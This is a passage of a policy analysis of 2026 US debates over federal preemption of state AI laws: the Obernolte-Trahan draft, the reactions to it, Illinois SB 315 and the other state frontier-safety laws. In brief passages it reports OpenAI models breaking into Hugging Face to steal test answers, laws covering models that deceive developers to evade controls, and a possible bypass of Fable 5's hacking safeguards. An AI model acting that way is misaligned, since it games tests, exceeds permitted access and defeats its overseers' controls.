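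The sponsors also point out that states could help enforce the law. Trahan's office calls this "cooperative federalism" and compares it with the federal children's online privacy law and the Clean Air Act. The comparison with the Clean Air Act is misleading, because that law generally lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones on pollution from factories and power plants, though not from new cars. Under Section 121, states could enforce the federal rules on frontier models but could not add to them. This addresses the worry that federal officials might neglect enforcement, but it doesn't help a state that considers the rules too weak.

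The best answer from the draft's supporters is that states could still regulate deployment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined in releasing the draft, said in the announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office that it would set a national standard for how companies develop models while preserving states' ability to protect children. Zweifel-Keegan similarly thinks the draft would let state laws on the use of AI multiply. This division fits the argument that development is an interstate matter and use is mostly a local one. But states can rely on it only if courts judge their laws mainly by wording. If courts judge them by effect instead, a company could challenge almost any strict law on chatbots by arguing that compliance would require retraining its model.

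### Blocking only what Congress replaces

Bullock proposes one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would block a type of state law only when it passed a federal rule of the same type. For the June draft, this would mean giving up state laws on transparency, incident reports and audits for catastrophic risk in exchange for the federal versions. He calls this "a very reasonable compromise". He suggests that Trahan and Obernolte amend Section 121 to make this clear if they believe it already works this way.

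A narrower clause might cover only state laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and release reports, report critical safety incidents, or hire auditors to assess catastrophic risk. It would block most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but not the other five laws in the table. Courts would have far fewer hard cases. They would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot law regulates training in practice, because a rule against chatbots flirting with children has no counterpart in the draft's federal rules.

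Blocking one kind of state law at a time also suits a technology that legislators do not yet understand well, because Congress at least knows what regulation it is giving up. LawAI notes that when Congress limited state regulation of the airlines in 1978, federal and state governments had been regulating air travel for decades, so Congress could pick out the particular state rules it wanted to displace. Congress has no comparable experience with AI.

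The main burden would fall on developers, who would still have to follow AB 2013 and any other state rules on training that had no federal counterpart. All fifty states could add more such rules, and supporters of a single national standard for development would have to return to Congress each time states found something new to regulate. Developers would probably want more than three years of relief from three similar laws in return for accepting federal audits and fines of up to $1 million a day.

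The drafters would also have to decide whether a state law matches a federal one when it imposes an equivalent duty or when it covers the same subject. Suppose a state required developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model. The draft has no federal licensing requirement, so matching by duty would let the state go ahead. Matching by subject would stop it, because Congress would already have legislated on catastrophic risk. Matching by subject would give companies one set of safety rules, but it would restore the ceiling that Carson and Haworth object to. If the clause matched by duty, states could impose stronger safeguards than Congress had chosen, including ones that could keep a model off the market.

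## Who backed the draft, who opposed it and why it stalled

On June 3, 2026, the day before the draft came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he was "very optimistic" about uniting members behind a national framework, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026). About a week later, he told reporters he had not reviewed the draft, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. By then, the Democrats leading their party's work on AI had rejected it, and the White House was negotiating a different deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn.

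### The six sponsors

Jay Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost no federal rules in exchange. He then spent months looking for a Democrat who would join him on a preemption bill, according to Bullock. To get a Democrat's support, he accepted audits and fines for the largest developers.

Lori Trahan was an unlikely partner for Obernolte. She had denounced the 2025 moratorium as "morally bankrupt", according to *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*. She attributed her work with him to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and made available only to a small group of partners. It could find thousands of security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Congress must act now on AI*, she noted the lack of any federal law on the most powerful AI systems and wrote, "After Mythos, I went to work trying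 to change that." She also recalled the 2020 closing of a Brooks Brothers clothing factory in Haverhill, Massachusetts, and argued that its workers had needed Congress to act years earlier.

Trahan wanted federal safety rules because of Mythos, but she seems to have agreed to suspend state rules to win Republican support. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two argued over how long the suspension should last and whether federal vetting of models should be compulsory. The Politico report adds that Trahan was not ruling out seeking a higher post among House Democrats. But a deal that angered her party could have hurt her chances as easily as helped them.

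Four other members joined in releasing the draft, and Congressman Jay Obernolte's office published their reasons. Two were Republicans. Erin Houchin of Indiana feared that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the country fall behind China, and Scott Franklin of Florida wanted clear rules and more accountability for advanced AI. The other two, both Democrats, endorsed a discussion more than the text. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia cited national security and jobs, and said Congress had to start a bipartisan conversation. Scott Peters of California called the draft "an encouraging first step" and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

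In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state but people use them in all fifty, so protection should not depend on where a person lives. They also thought that only a law written by both parties would survive a change of control in Washington.

### Who objected to what

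The table lists the main responses. Some critics objected to the limits on state law, and others to the federal rules for developers.

| Who | Response | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' AI commission | Opposed | Issues left out; Lieu had also balked at preemption |
| Chip Roy, Texas Republican | Opposed | Too much preemption |
| White House | No clear position | Skeptical of strict rules for developers |
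| House Republican leaders | Noncommittal | None stated |
| OpenAI | Favorable | None specified |
| Anthropic | Set conditions for any preemption | Too much preemption unless the federal law is strong |
| NetChoice | Favorable | Developer rules too intrusive |
| Center for Data Innovation | Favorable | Details of the audits and preemption |
| Safety groups | Opposed | Too much preemption |
| Unions | Opposed | Too much preemption; too generous to AI companies |
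| Consumer groups | Opposed | Too much preemption; developer rules too weak |
| State legislators | Opposed | Too much preemption |

None of them publicly complained that the draft blocked too few state laws, although the White House had asked for much more in March.

### Congress and the White House

The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group, rejected the draft on the day it came out. Its co-chairs were Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks.

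The statement does not mention preemption. At a press conference the following Tuesday, Lieu said the draft would not work "because there's a lot of issues it does not cover", The Center Square reported. But he and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who was open to a bipartisan deal, had earlier balked at supporting Obernolte's preemption requirements, according to Wendler and colleagues. Lieu promised that the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year.

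Republican Chip Roy, a staunch conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. The House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026) records a March promise by Johnson, Steve Scalise and three committee chairmen to act on the White House's plan. The chairmen were Brett Guthrie of Energy and Commerce, Jim Jordan of Judiciary and Brian Babin of Science. But in June, Republican leaders were silent or noncommittal about the draft. Johnson said the House would take up AI legislation once it could "build consensus around a package".

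In the Senate, Ted Cruz had supported the White House framework in March, and Maria Cantwell had said it "identifies key areas to address", according to Lawfare. Their responses suggested that both senior members of the Commerce Committee had some interest in a deal, but Cantwell's remark was not an endorsement of preemption.

The White House had its own plans. Blackburn was leading talks on trading preemption for online safety laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Her spokesperson said the package would not be a "blanket pre-emption" of AI laws. On June 8, four days after the draft came out, Axios concluded that the draft was unlikely to be the bill that set AI policy in that Congress.

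The administration never spelled out its objections to the draft, but the March framework suggests what they were. The White House had opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body, and the draft would let CAISI write binding rules for audits. The White House had also wanted to limit state rules on the use of AI, and the draft would not limit them. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the draft also omits copyright and digital replicas. It has no child safety rules either, which left its supporters with less to offer in exchange for votes. A spokesperson told the Daily Signal that Obernolte wanted Congress to pass those rules separately (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

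### AI companies and trade groups

OpenAI had been asking for a federal law before the draft appeared. It published a blueprint for one on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. On July 15 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support.

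But OpenAI had another way to get uniform rules. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. Lehane thought California, New York and Illinois were already doing this for frontier safety. The strategy would not stop a state from adding stricter rules later, so OpenAI still had reason to want a federal law, but a less urgent one than if the three states had passed conflicting laws.

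Anthropic was much more demanding. On June 10, it urged Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). It also wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that Congress preempt state laws only for the functions it had chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and that courts resolve ambiguity in the states' favor. Under this proposal, following the federal rules would not protect a company from state lawsuits.

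Anthropic's test is close to the one-to-one preemption that Bullock proposed. The draft would fail that test because it would block more kinds of state law than it replaced. Anthropic had supported several state transparency laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough.

NetChoice, a trade group, disliked the audits but called the rest of the draft "a great start". It praised the sponsors for punishing people who misuse AI instead of imposing what it considered unfair liability on developers. The Center for Data Innovation, which had dismissed Blackburn's draft in March, took this one seriously. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado endorsed the draft's audits and single federal standard but wanted the computing threshold to change as models advanced. She also asked the sponsors to take account of states' concerns about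 how much state law the draft would block and for how long.

The draft's industry critics therefore mostly wanted to amend it. Its status as a discussion draft may have made this easier, because a company could welcome the preemption while lobbying to weaken the audits.

### Campaigners, unions and state officials

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preempting state laws a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Both groups wanted federal safety rules and might have backed the draft if it had not preempted state laws.

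The unions were harsher. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" and gave it a "hard no". They opposed it despite its workforce title, which would have made employers disclose when AI contributed to a mass layoff but would not have prevented the job losses.

On June 18, more than 100 organizations asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. The signatories included several large unions, Common Sense Media, the Writers Guild of America West and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), concedes that the draft has worthwhile provisions but argues that Congress could pass them separately. The signatories also complained that the draft would not keep a dangerous product off the market.

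Their most original argument was that a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case against a rich company if it threatened years of litigation over preemption. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," they wrote. They gave the example of AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from certain AI systems, whose critics had said it would force companies to change how they trained their models. The example shows how easily an opponent can describe a rule about a product as a rule about training, but it does not show that states would back down, because those critics were not suing under a preemption clause.

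Consumer groups attacked both the federal rules and the preemption. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Ben Winters predicted a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" that would let companies carry on as before. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, J.B. Branch called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". He doubted that Congress would write good safeguards for AI, since it had failed to do so for children's safety and data privacy.

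At an ARI press conference, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that the draft did not address discrimination, Route Fifty reported. She warned that faulty AI systems could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care. The draft would leave general civil rights laws in place, as Trahan said, but it would add no new protection against such systems.

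The state legislators who wrote to Congress on June 16 included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In Massachusetts, State Senator Michael Moore and other lawmakers warned Trahan that a federal framework could gut consumer protections, including data privacy laws. On June 17, local advocacy groups urged her to reconsider the preemption.

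### Advertising and campaign money

ARI started advertising against Trahan in Massachusetts the week the draft came out. It spent a six-figure sum on two commercials, according to Keller. One showed footage of 1960s civil rights marches, then warned that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and accused Trahan of taking their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots and suicide, then asked viewers to call her office.

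The commercials were much cruder than Carson's own argument. In a Boston Globe article that Keller quotes, Carson conceded that the draft would preserve many state rules on deployed AI and that Trahan was right to seek federal standards. Trahan replied that the sponsors had taken the toughest state laws and made them national. She had only token opposition for reelection, so the commercials were unlikely to unseat her, but they could discourage other Democrats from joining her.

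Much larger sums were going into the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light national rules for AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which Carson helps lead. That group supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards. The money gave members of Congress a reason to think about AI before an election, but there is no evidence that it changed anyone's position on the draft.

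### The White House's own moves in June

On June 2, two days before the draft came out, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government review certain frontier models before release. An earlier version would have given officials access 90 days in advance, but the final order cut this to 30, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The order also explicitly rejected mandatory licensing or clearance.

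Ten days later the administration acted much more forcefully when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers. The order also covered Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government its researchers might have found a way around those safeguards, but that Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The Commerce Department gave no official explanation for the controls. On June 18 Obernolte and Franklin joined Lieu and Liccardo in asking Secretary Howard Lutnick what risk he had seen and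 whether other companies should expect the same treatment. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced.

The June 2 order probably reduced the White House's need for a new law, because the administration now had a testing program without giving Democrats anything in return. But the program was voluntary, and Obernolte and Trahan used that to argue for their draft. They opened their joint article with the order, then asked whether the country's laws could keep up.

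The export controls increased the pressure for legislation. Bullock thought they showed a federal law was urgently needed, and *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues there was now "more room than ever" for a deal. The letter to Lutnick partly supports this view, since Lieu signed it with Obernolte two weeks after rejecting the draft. But the four members asked for an explanation and did not propose a law.

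The controls were also a better argument for some federal law than for this draft. The draft relies on private audits and gives no agency a veto over a model's release, so it would not have settled when the government may take a model away from users. The controls also cannot explain the draft's poor reception, because Lieu had rejected it and the White House had begun talks with Blackburn before June 12.

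### Lobbying and the election calendar

There is little evidence that lobbying caused the stall. Lieu and Liccardo had balked at preemption before the draft came out, and Trahan went on defending it after ARI's commercials. But Lieu cited "intense" pushback from civil rights, labor and AI safety groups, so their campaign probably made it easier for Democrats to reject the draft quickly. Lobbying by the technology industry explains less, because OpenAI and NetChoice wanted Congress to pass a national law, though NetChoice also wanted weaker audits.

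Congress had little time to pass the draft. Wendler and colleagues called it the "last realistic chance" for federal AI rules before the midterms, and Congress would recess in August. The draft fell under several committees, and Obernolte planned to introduce it as a set of separate bills. He would have needed a lot of cooperation to get them through the House in two months, and then 60 votes in the Senate.

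Lack of time does not fully explain why the draft stalled. The Democratic commission rejected it on its first day, and preemption had already failed twice in 2025, when no midterm election was close. Members also kept writing new bills after June, including the FRONTIER Act in July.

The election may have mattered more because it gave Democrats a reason to wait. Axios noted that if they won the House in November, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's deal and concede less on preemption. The same prospect should have made Republican leaders eager to settle while they still controlled the House, but they did not push the draft. This suggests they disliked its terms or doubted they could pass it.

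### Party divisions and missing leadership

Both parties were divided. Democrats Trahan, Subramanyam and Peters supported a draft that their party's AI commission rejected. Broadband Breakfast noted, in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), that House Democratic leaders were building their own AI agenda for the midterms. Among Republicans, Obernolte had accepted binding rules that the White House was reluctant to impose, Roy rejected preemption altogether, and Blackburn wanted protections for children and artists that the draft lacked.

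These divisions made it hard for either party to deliver a bloc of votes. In the House, the Republican majority was so small that a few members like Roy could force Johnson to look for Democratic votes, and the commission had just made those votes harder to find. Congress still passes laws on many subjects that divide both parties, but here members disagreed mostly about preemption and what Congress should offer in exchange for it.

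Lack of support from leaders best explains why the draft stopped so early. Obernolte chaired the House Republican Policy Committee, a party post, but neither he nor Trahan had a leadership role on the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Bullock thought neither had the backing of their party's leaders. Many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A chairman who wanted the draft to move could at least have scheduled a markup once Obernolte introduced the bills.

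Yet leadership support had not been enough in 2025. Cruz's moratorium failed that summer, and preemption in the defense bill later failed despite backing from Trump and Scalise. Johnson's remark about waiting for consensus also suggests that leaders held back partly because they saw no majority. Their silence contributed to the stall, but it was probably also a result of the dispute over preemption.

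### Was any preemption clause acceptable?

Preemption was the biggest obstacle to the draft. Roy, the safety groups, the unions and state legislators from both parties all objected to it, and it had helped defeat both attempts in 2025. The draft's sponsors had shortened the block on state laws from ten years to three, limited it to model development and added federal safety rules. Even so, only three House Democrats publicly supported the draft, and two of them stressed that it was a beginning.

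A preemption clause that clearly blocked only the state frontier laws Congress was replacing might have won support from both parties, but nobody tested that version on members of Congress in June. Bullock expected most AI safety groups to support the draft or become neutral with that wording, and he thought child safety advocates might do the same. Anthropic was open to narrow preemption as part of a strong law. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would require a compromise between the parties.

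A narrower clause would also have made the draft less attractive to the Republicans and trade groups that valued a single national standard. It would not have addressed Lieu's complaint about issues missing from the draft or the unions' complaint about jobs.

The best-supported conclusion is that in June 2026 nobody had found a deal that enough members of both parties would accept. The organizations that signed the June 18 letter wanted "far stronger protections than the state laws on each area it would erase". The White House wanted a bill that would override more state laws than the draft did and put fewer duties on developers.

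## Illinois SB 315 and the state laws on frontier models

On May 27, 2026, eight days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for SB 315, a bill on the safety of frontier models. California and New York already had similar laws. Unlike those laws, SB 315 requires a yearly audit by an outside firm.

### How Illinois passed the bill

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, took up SB 315, which had been idle since April 2025. She filed the first of four amendments on May 11, and the Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 on May 21, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Lawmakers wanted to extend a "de facto" national standard, partly at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026).

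The main dispute was over the audits. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. The sponsors then added qualifications for auditors and rules to protect company secrets, and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. Some of these changes came from Senate Republicans and some from Anthropic. Curran and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, later signed on as sponsors.

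Illinois Republicans could vote for safety rules without giving up state power in return, a choice the June draft did not offer members of Congress. Their support suggests that preemption divided politicians more than the safety rules did. It is weaker evidence about Republicans in Washington, where the White House was reluctant to put new duties on developers. California's SB 53 had less Republican support than the Illinois bill. It had only Democratic sponsors and passed the Senate in a final vote of 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

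OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm and would have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Several technology trade groups opposed SB 315. After it passed, NetChoice asked the governor to veto it or at least remove the audit requirement (*Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315*, 2026).

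Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to hire auditors, though Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. Kudon had a better point about startups that adapt someone else's large model, because the definition of a frontier model includes the computation used in the original training run. Such a startup might have to publish release reports and report accidents, but not hire an auditor.

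The White House seems to have taken no public position on SB 315. Levy reported that it had told Utah lawmakers in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to a similar bill, which then stalled. Asked about Trump's threats against state AI laws, Edly-Allen answered, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thought the Illinois law was more burdensome than the administration appeared to want, but was unsure whether that would lead to a federal challenge.

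Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. He said it made Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

### What the law requires

Most of the duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resemble those in the June draft, which drew on the state laws. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish release reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

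The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident is partly narrower and partly broader than the June draft's. Under the Illinois definition, a developer would generally have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone died or was injured. The June draft has no such condition. But Illinois also counts cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The June draft omits these cases, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. California and New York use the same definition as Illinois. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only California's law was in force. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in to the state, because the models stole test answers and apparently injured nobody.

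From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements for safety frameworks and public reports, including the duty to follow its own framework.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and gives one executive the power to stop a release. The auditor would check that the staff ran the tests, that the company reported the results honestly, and that the executive had that power. The auditor would not have to decide whether the tests were good enough to catch a dangerous model. Under the June draft, auditors would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

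The Illinois audit also leaves out some of the law's other duties. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in separate sections, so the auditor would review them only where the company's framework covers them.

The auditor must report in writing whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company may make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

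Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the law gives private citizens no new right to sue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
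| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except safety plans and audits |

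### How the states copied one another

Daniel Didech, the Democrat who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, told colleagues that its provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California", the television station WAND reported. The texts of the bill and the two state laws support his claim.

Most of the wording comes from California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its drafters drew on ideas from a report by a state working group of experts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's legislature had by then passed the RAISE Act, which had different definitions and much higher penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, then signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

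The amendment replaced the text of New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the new version has California's $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier amendment had removed a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

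The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover, from risk thresholds to the dangers of using a model internally. New York and Illinois list the same ten in the same order. All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words and specify that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

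Illinois also copied two requirements from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which makes large frontier developers file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. With them, Illinois copied what looks like a drafting mistake. Both laws set penalties for operating a "large frontier model" without filing the statement, but neither defines that term, only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

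Connecticut also passed AI rules in the spring of 2026, but they do not appear to include a comprehensive law on frontier safety. Levy and the Future of Privacy Forum describe requirements on companion chatbots, the use of AI in employment, labels for AI-generated content, and mass layoffs. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier safety law, after California and New York.

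Other states were considering similar steps. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia legislators dropped a plan to license private auditors, and the state then decided to study the idea.

### Do three state laws make a national standard?

The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three state laws on frontier models apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states, wherever the company is based. The firm advises developers to set up a single compliance program for all three.

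This works because a company usually trains a model once and then offers it across the country. A developer could in theory train a separate model for Illinois, but that would be enormously expensive and achieve little, since most of the duties concern how the company manages risk. When a company protects its model weights from theft, the protection benefits people in every state, and anyone in the country can read a safety framework published for one state.

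A developer could instead withdraw from a state whose rules it disliked. That threat might be realistic against a small state acting alone, but leaving California, New York and Illinois together would be very expensive.

On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of all three laws, according to Crowell & Moring. But it is hard to tell how much the laws have changed how companies handle risk. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law's main effect on those companies may be to stop them from abandoning or ignoring their frameworks.

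The national standard is also incomplete, because people in other states benefit from the safety rules but their governments do not get the same information or powers. A developer would report an incident to the authorities in California, New York and Illinois, and those reports are exempt from public records laws. Ohio's attorney general, for example, would have no right to see them and could not sue a company for breaking another state's frontier law.

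When the laws differ, companies tend to follow the strictest one everywhere. A company that must investigate an incident and report it to New York within 72 hours gains little from having 15 days to report it to California. The Illinois audits will likewise cover frameworks that apply to a company's frontier models wherever they are used.

Any large state can therefore tighten the standard for the whole country. Kudon complained that the Illinois audits broke with a plan for three states "all following the same framework" in the first year of these laws. According to MultiState, New York's RAISE Act already lets the state's regulator consider requiring additional reports.

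Companies may want stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the state to require developers to have stronger cybersecurity and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

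Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules might be necessary but could also give OpenAI a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, warning Newsom that young companies often could not afford to comply. The concern is reasonable if California extends the rules to small developers, but less so if it keeps the $500 million threshold.

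Lehane wants states to stay close to a short list of common rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. He warns that adding more could produce the patchwork that companies fear. In mid-2026, though, the three laws on frontier safety differed on only a few points, so the patchwork was still mostly a prediction.

Legislators in Illinois and California want uniform rules within their own states. Illinois bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and California blocks local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

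The three states also allow for a federal standard that does not preempt their laws. California and New York may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, but only if that law also requires comparable audits. The June draft would probably have met California's test, since both usually give developers 15 days to report an incident. It would probably have failed New York's and Illinois's, because those states allow only 72 hours.

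### Vague standards and vague promises

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". NetChoice, which had already told lawmakers that no such standards exist, warned the governor that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to do something impossible. Ninia Linero of TechNet, another trade group, warned that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Didech replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

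I think the objection is overstated. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audit only tests whether a company has followed its own published plan, and that auditors have until 2028 to prepare. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without an agreed measure of model safety. Assessing internal controls will take more judgment, though, and two auditors could reasonably apply different standards.

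The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Illinois bars them from basing payment on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the law does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an accounting firm could audit a developer while selling it tax advice. A developer could also replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year, because the law sets no minimum term for auditors.

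A capable regulator might catch a lenient audit. In Illinois the job falls to the state's emergency management agency, which cannot license auditors. Money may be less of a problem than expertise, since developers will pay the agency's costs for running the program. Lehane argues that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. The Illinois law largely avoids such reviews by leaving the technical work to auditors, but the agency still needs to know enough to recognize a bad audit.

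The agency may also see too little of the audits, because developers only have to give it and the attorney general a redacted version of the report. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain why, and the law does not specify who decides whether a redaction is justified. The attorney general would presumably have to go to court to see the rest.

Even a strict auditor can do little with a vague safety plan. The NYU center quotes one company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input" as a promise nobody can audit. The company could keep that promise without ever consulting an outside expert. The penalties make this problem worse. A developer can owe up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that promises specific tests by specific dates takes on more legal risk than one that promises to consider testing.

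The penalties are small, which limits that effect. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it, and the state laws, unlike the June draft, do not count each day of a continuing violation separately. The largest developers may care more about the embarrassment of having to publish a bad audit.

New York has the best chance of making companies write better plans. Its law requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics, and its regulator can issue rules. The NYU center wants other states to go further and set minimum standards for the plans.

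## Trump's order against state AI laws and how states responded

In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump threatened to sue states over AI laws and cut off some of their federal money. Republican leaders had given up on adding preemption to the defense bill nine days earlier. New York and Illinois completed their frontier AI laws afterward. By mid-June 2026, the administration had joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and apparently had not penalized any state financially. But pressure from Washington seems to have helped stop bills in two Republican states, Florida and Utah.

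### What Trump ordered

Trump's 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. He argued that state laws formed a patchwork, that some reached beyond state borders, and that others pushed companies to build ideological bias into their models. He singled out only Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might "force AI models to produce false results".

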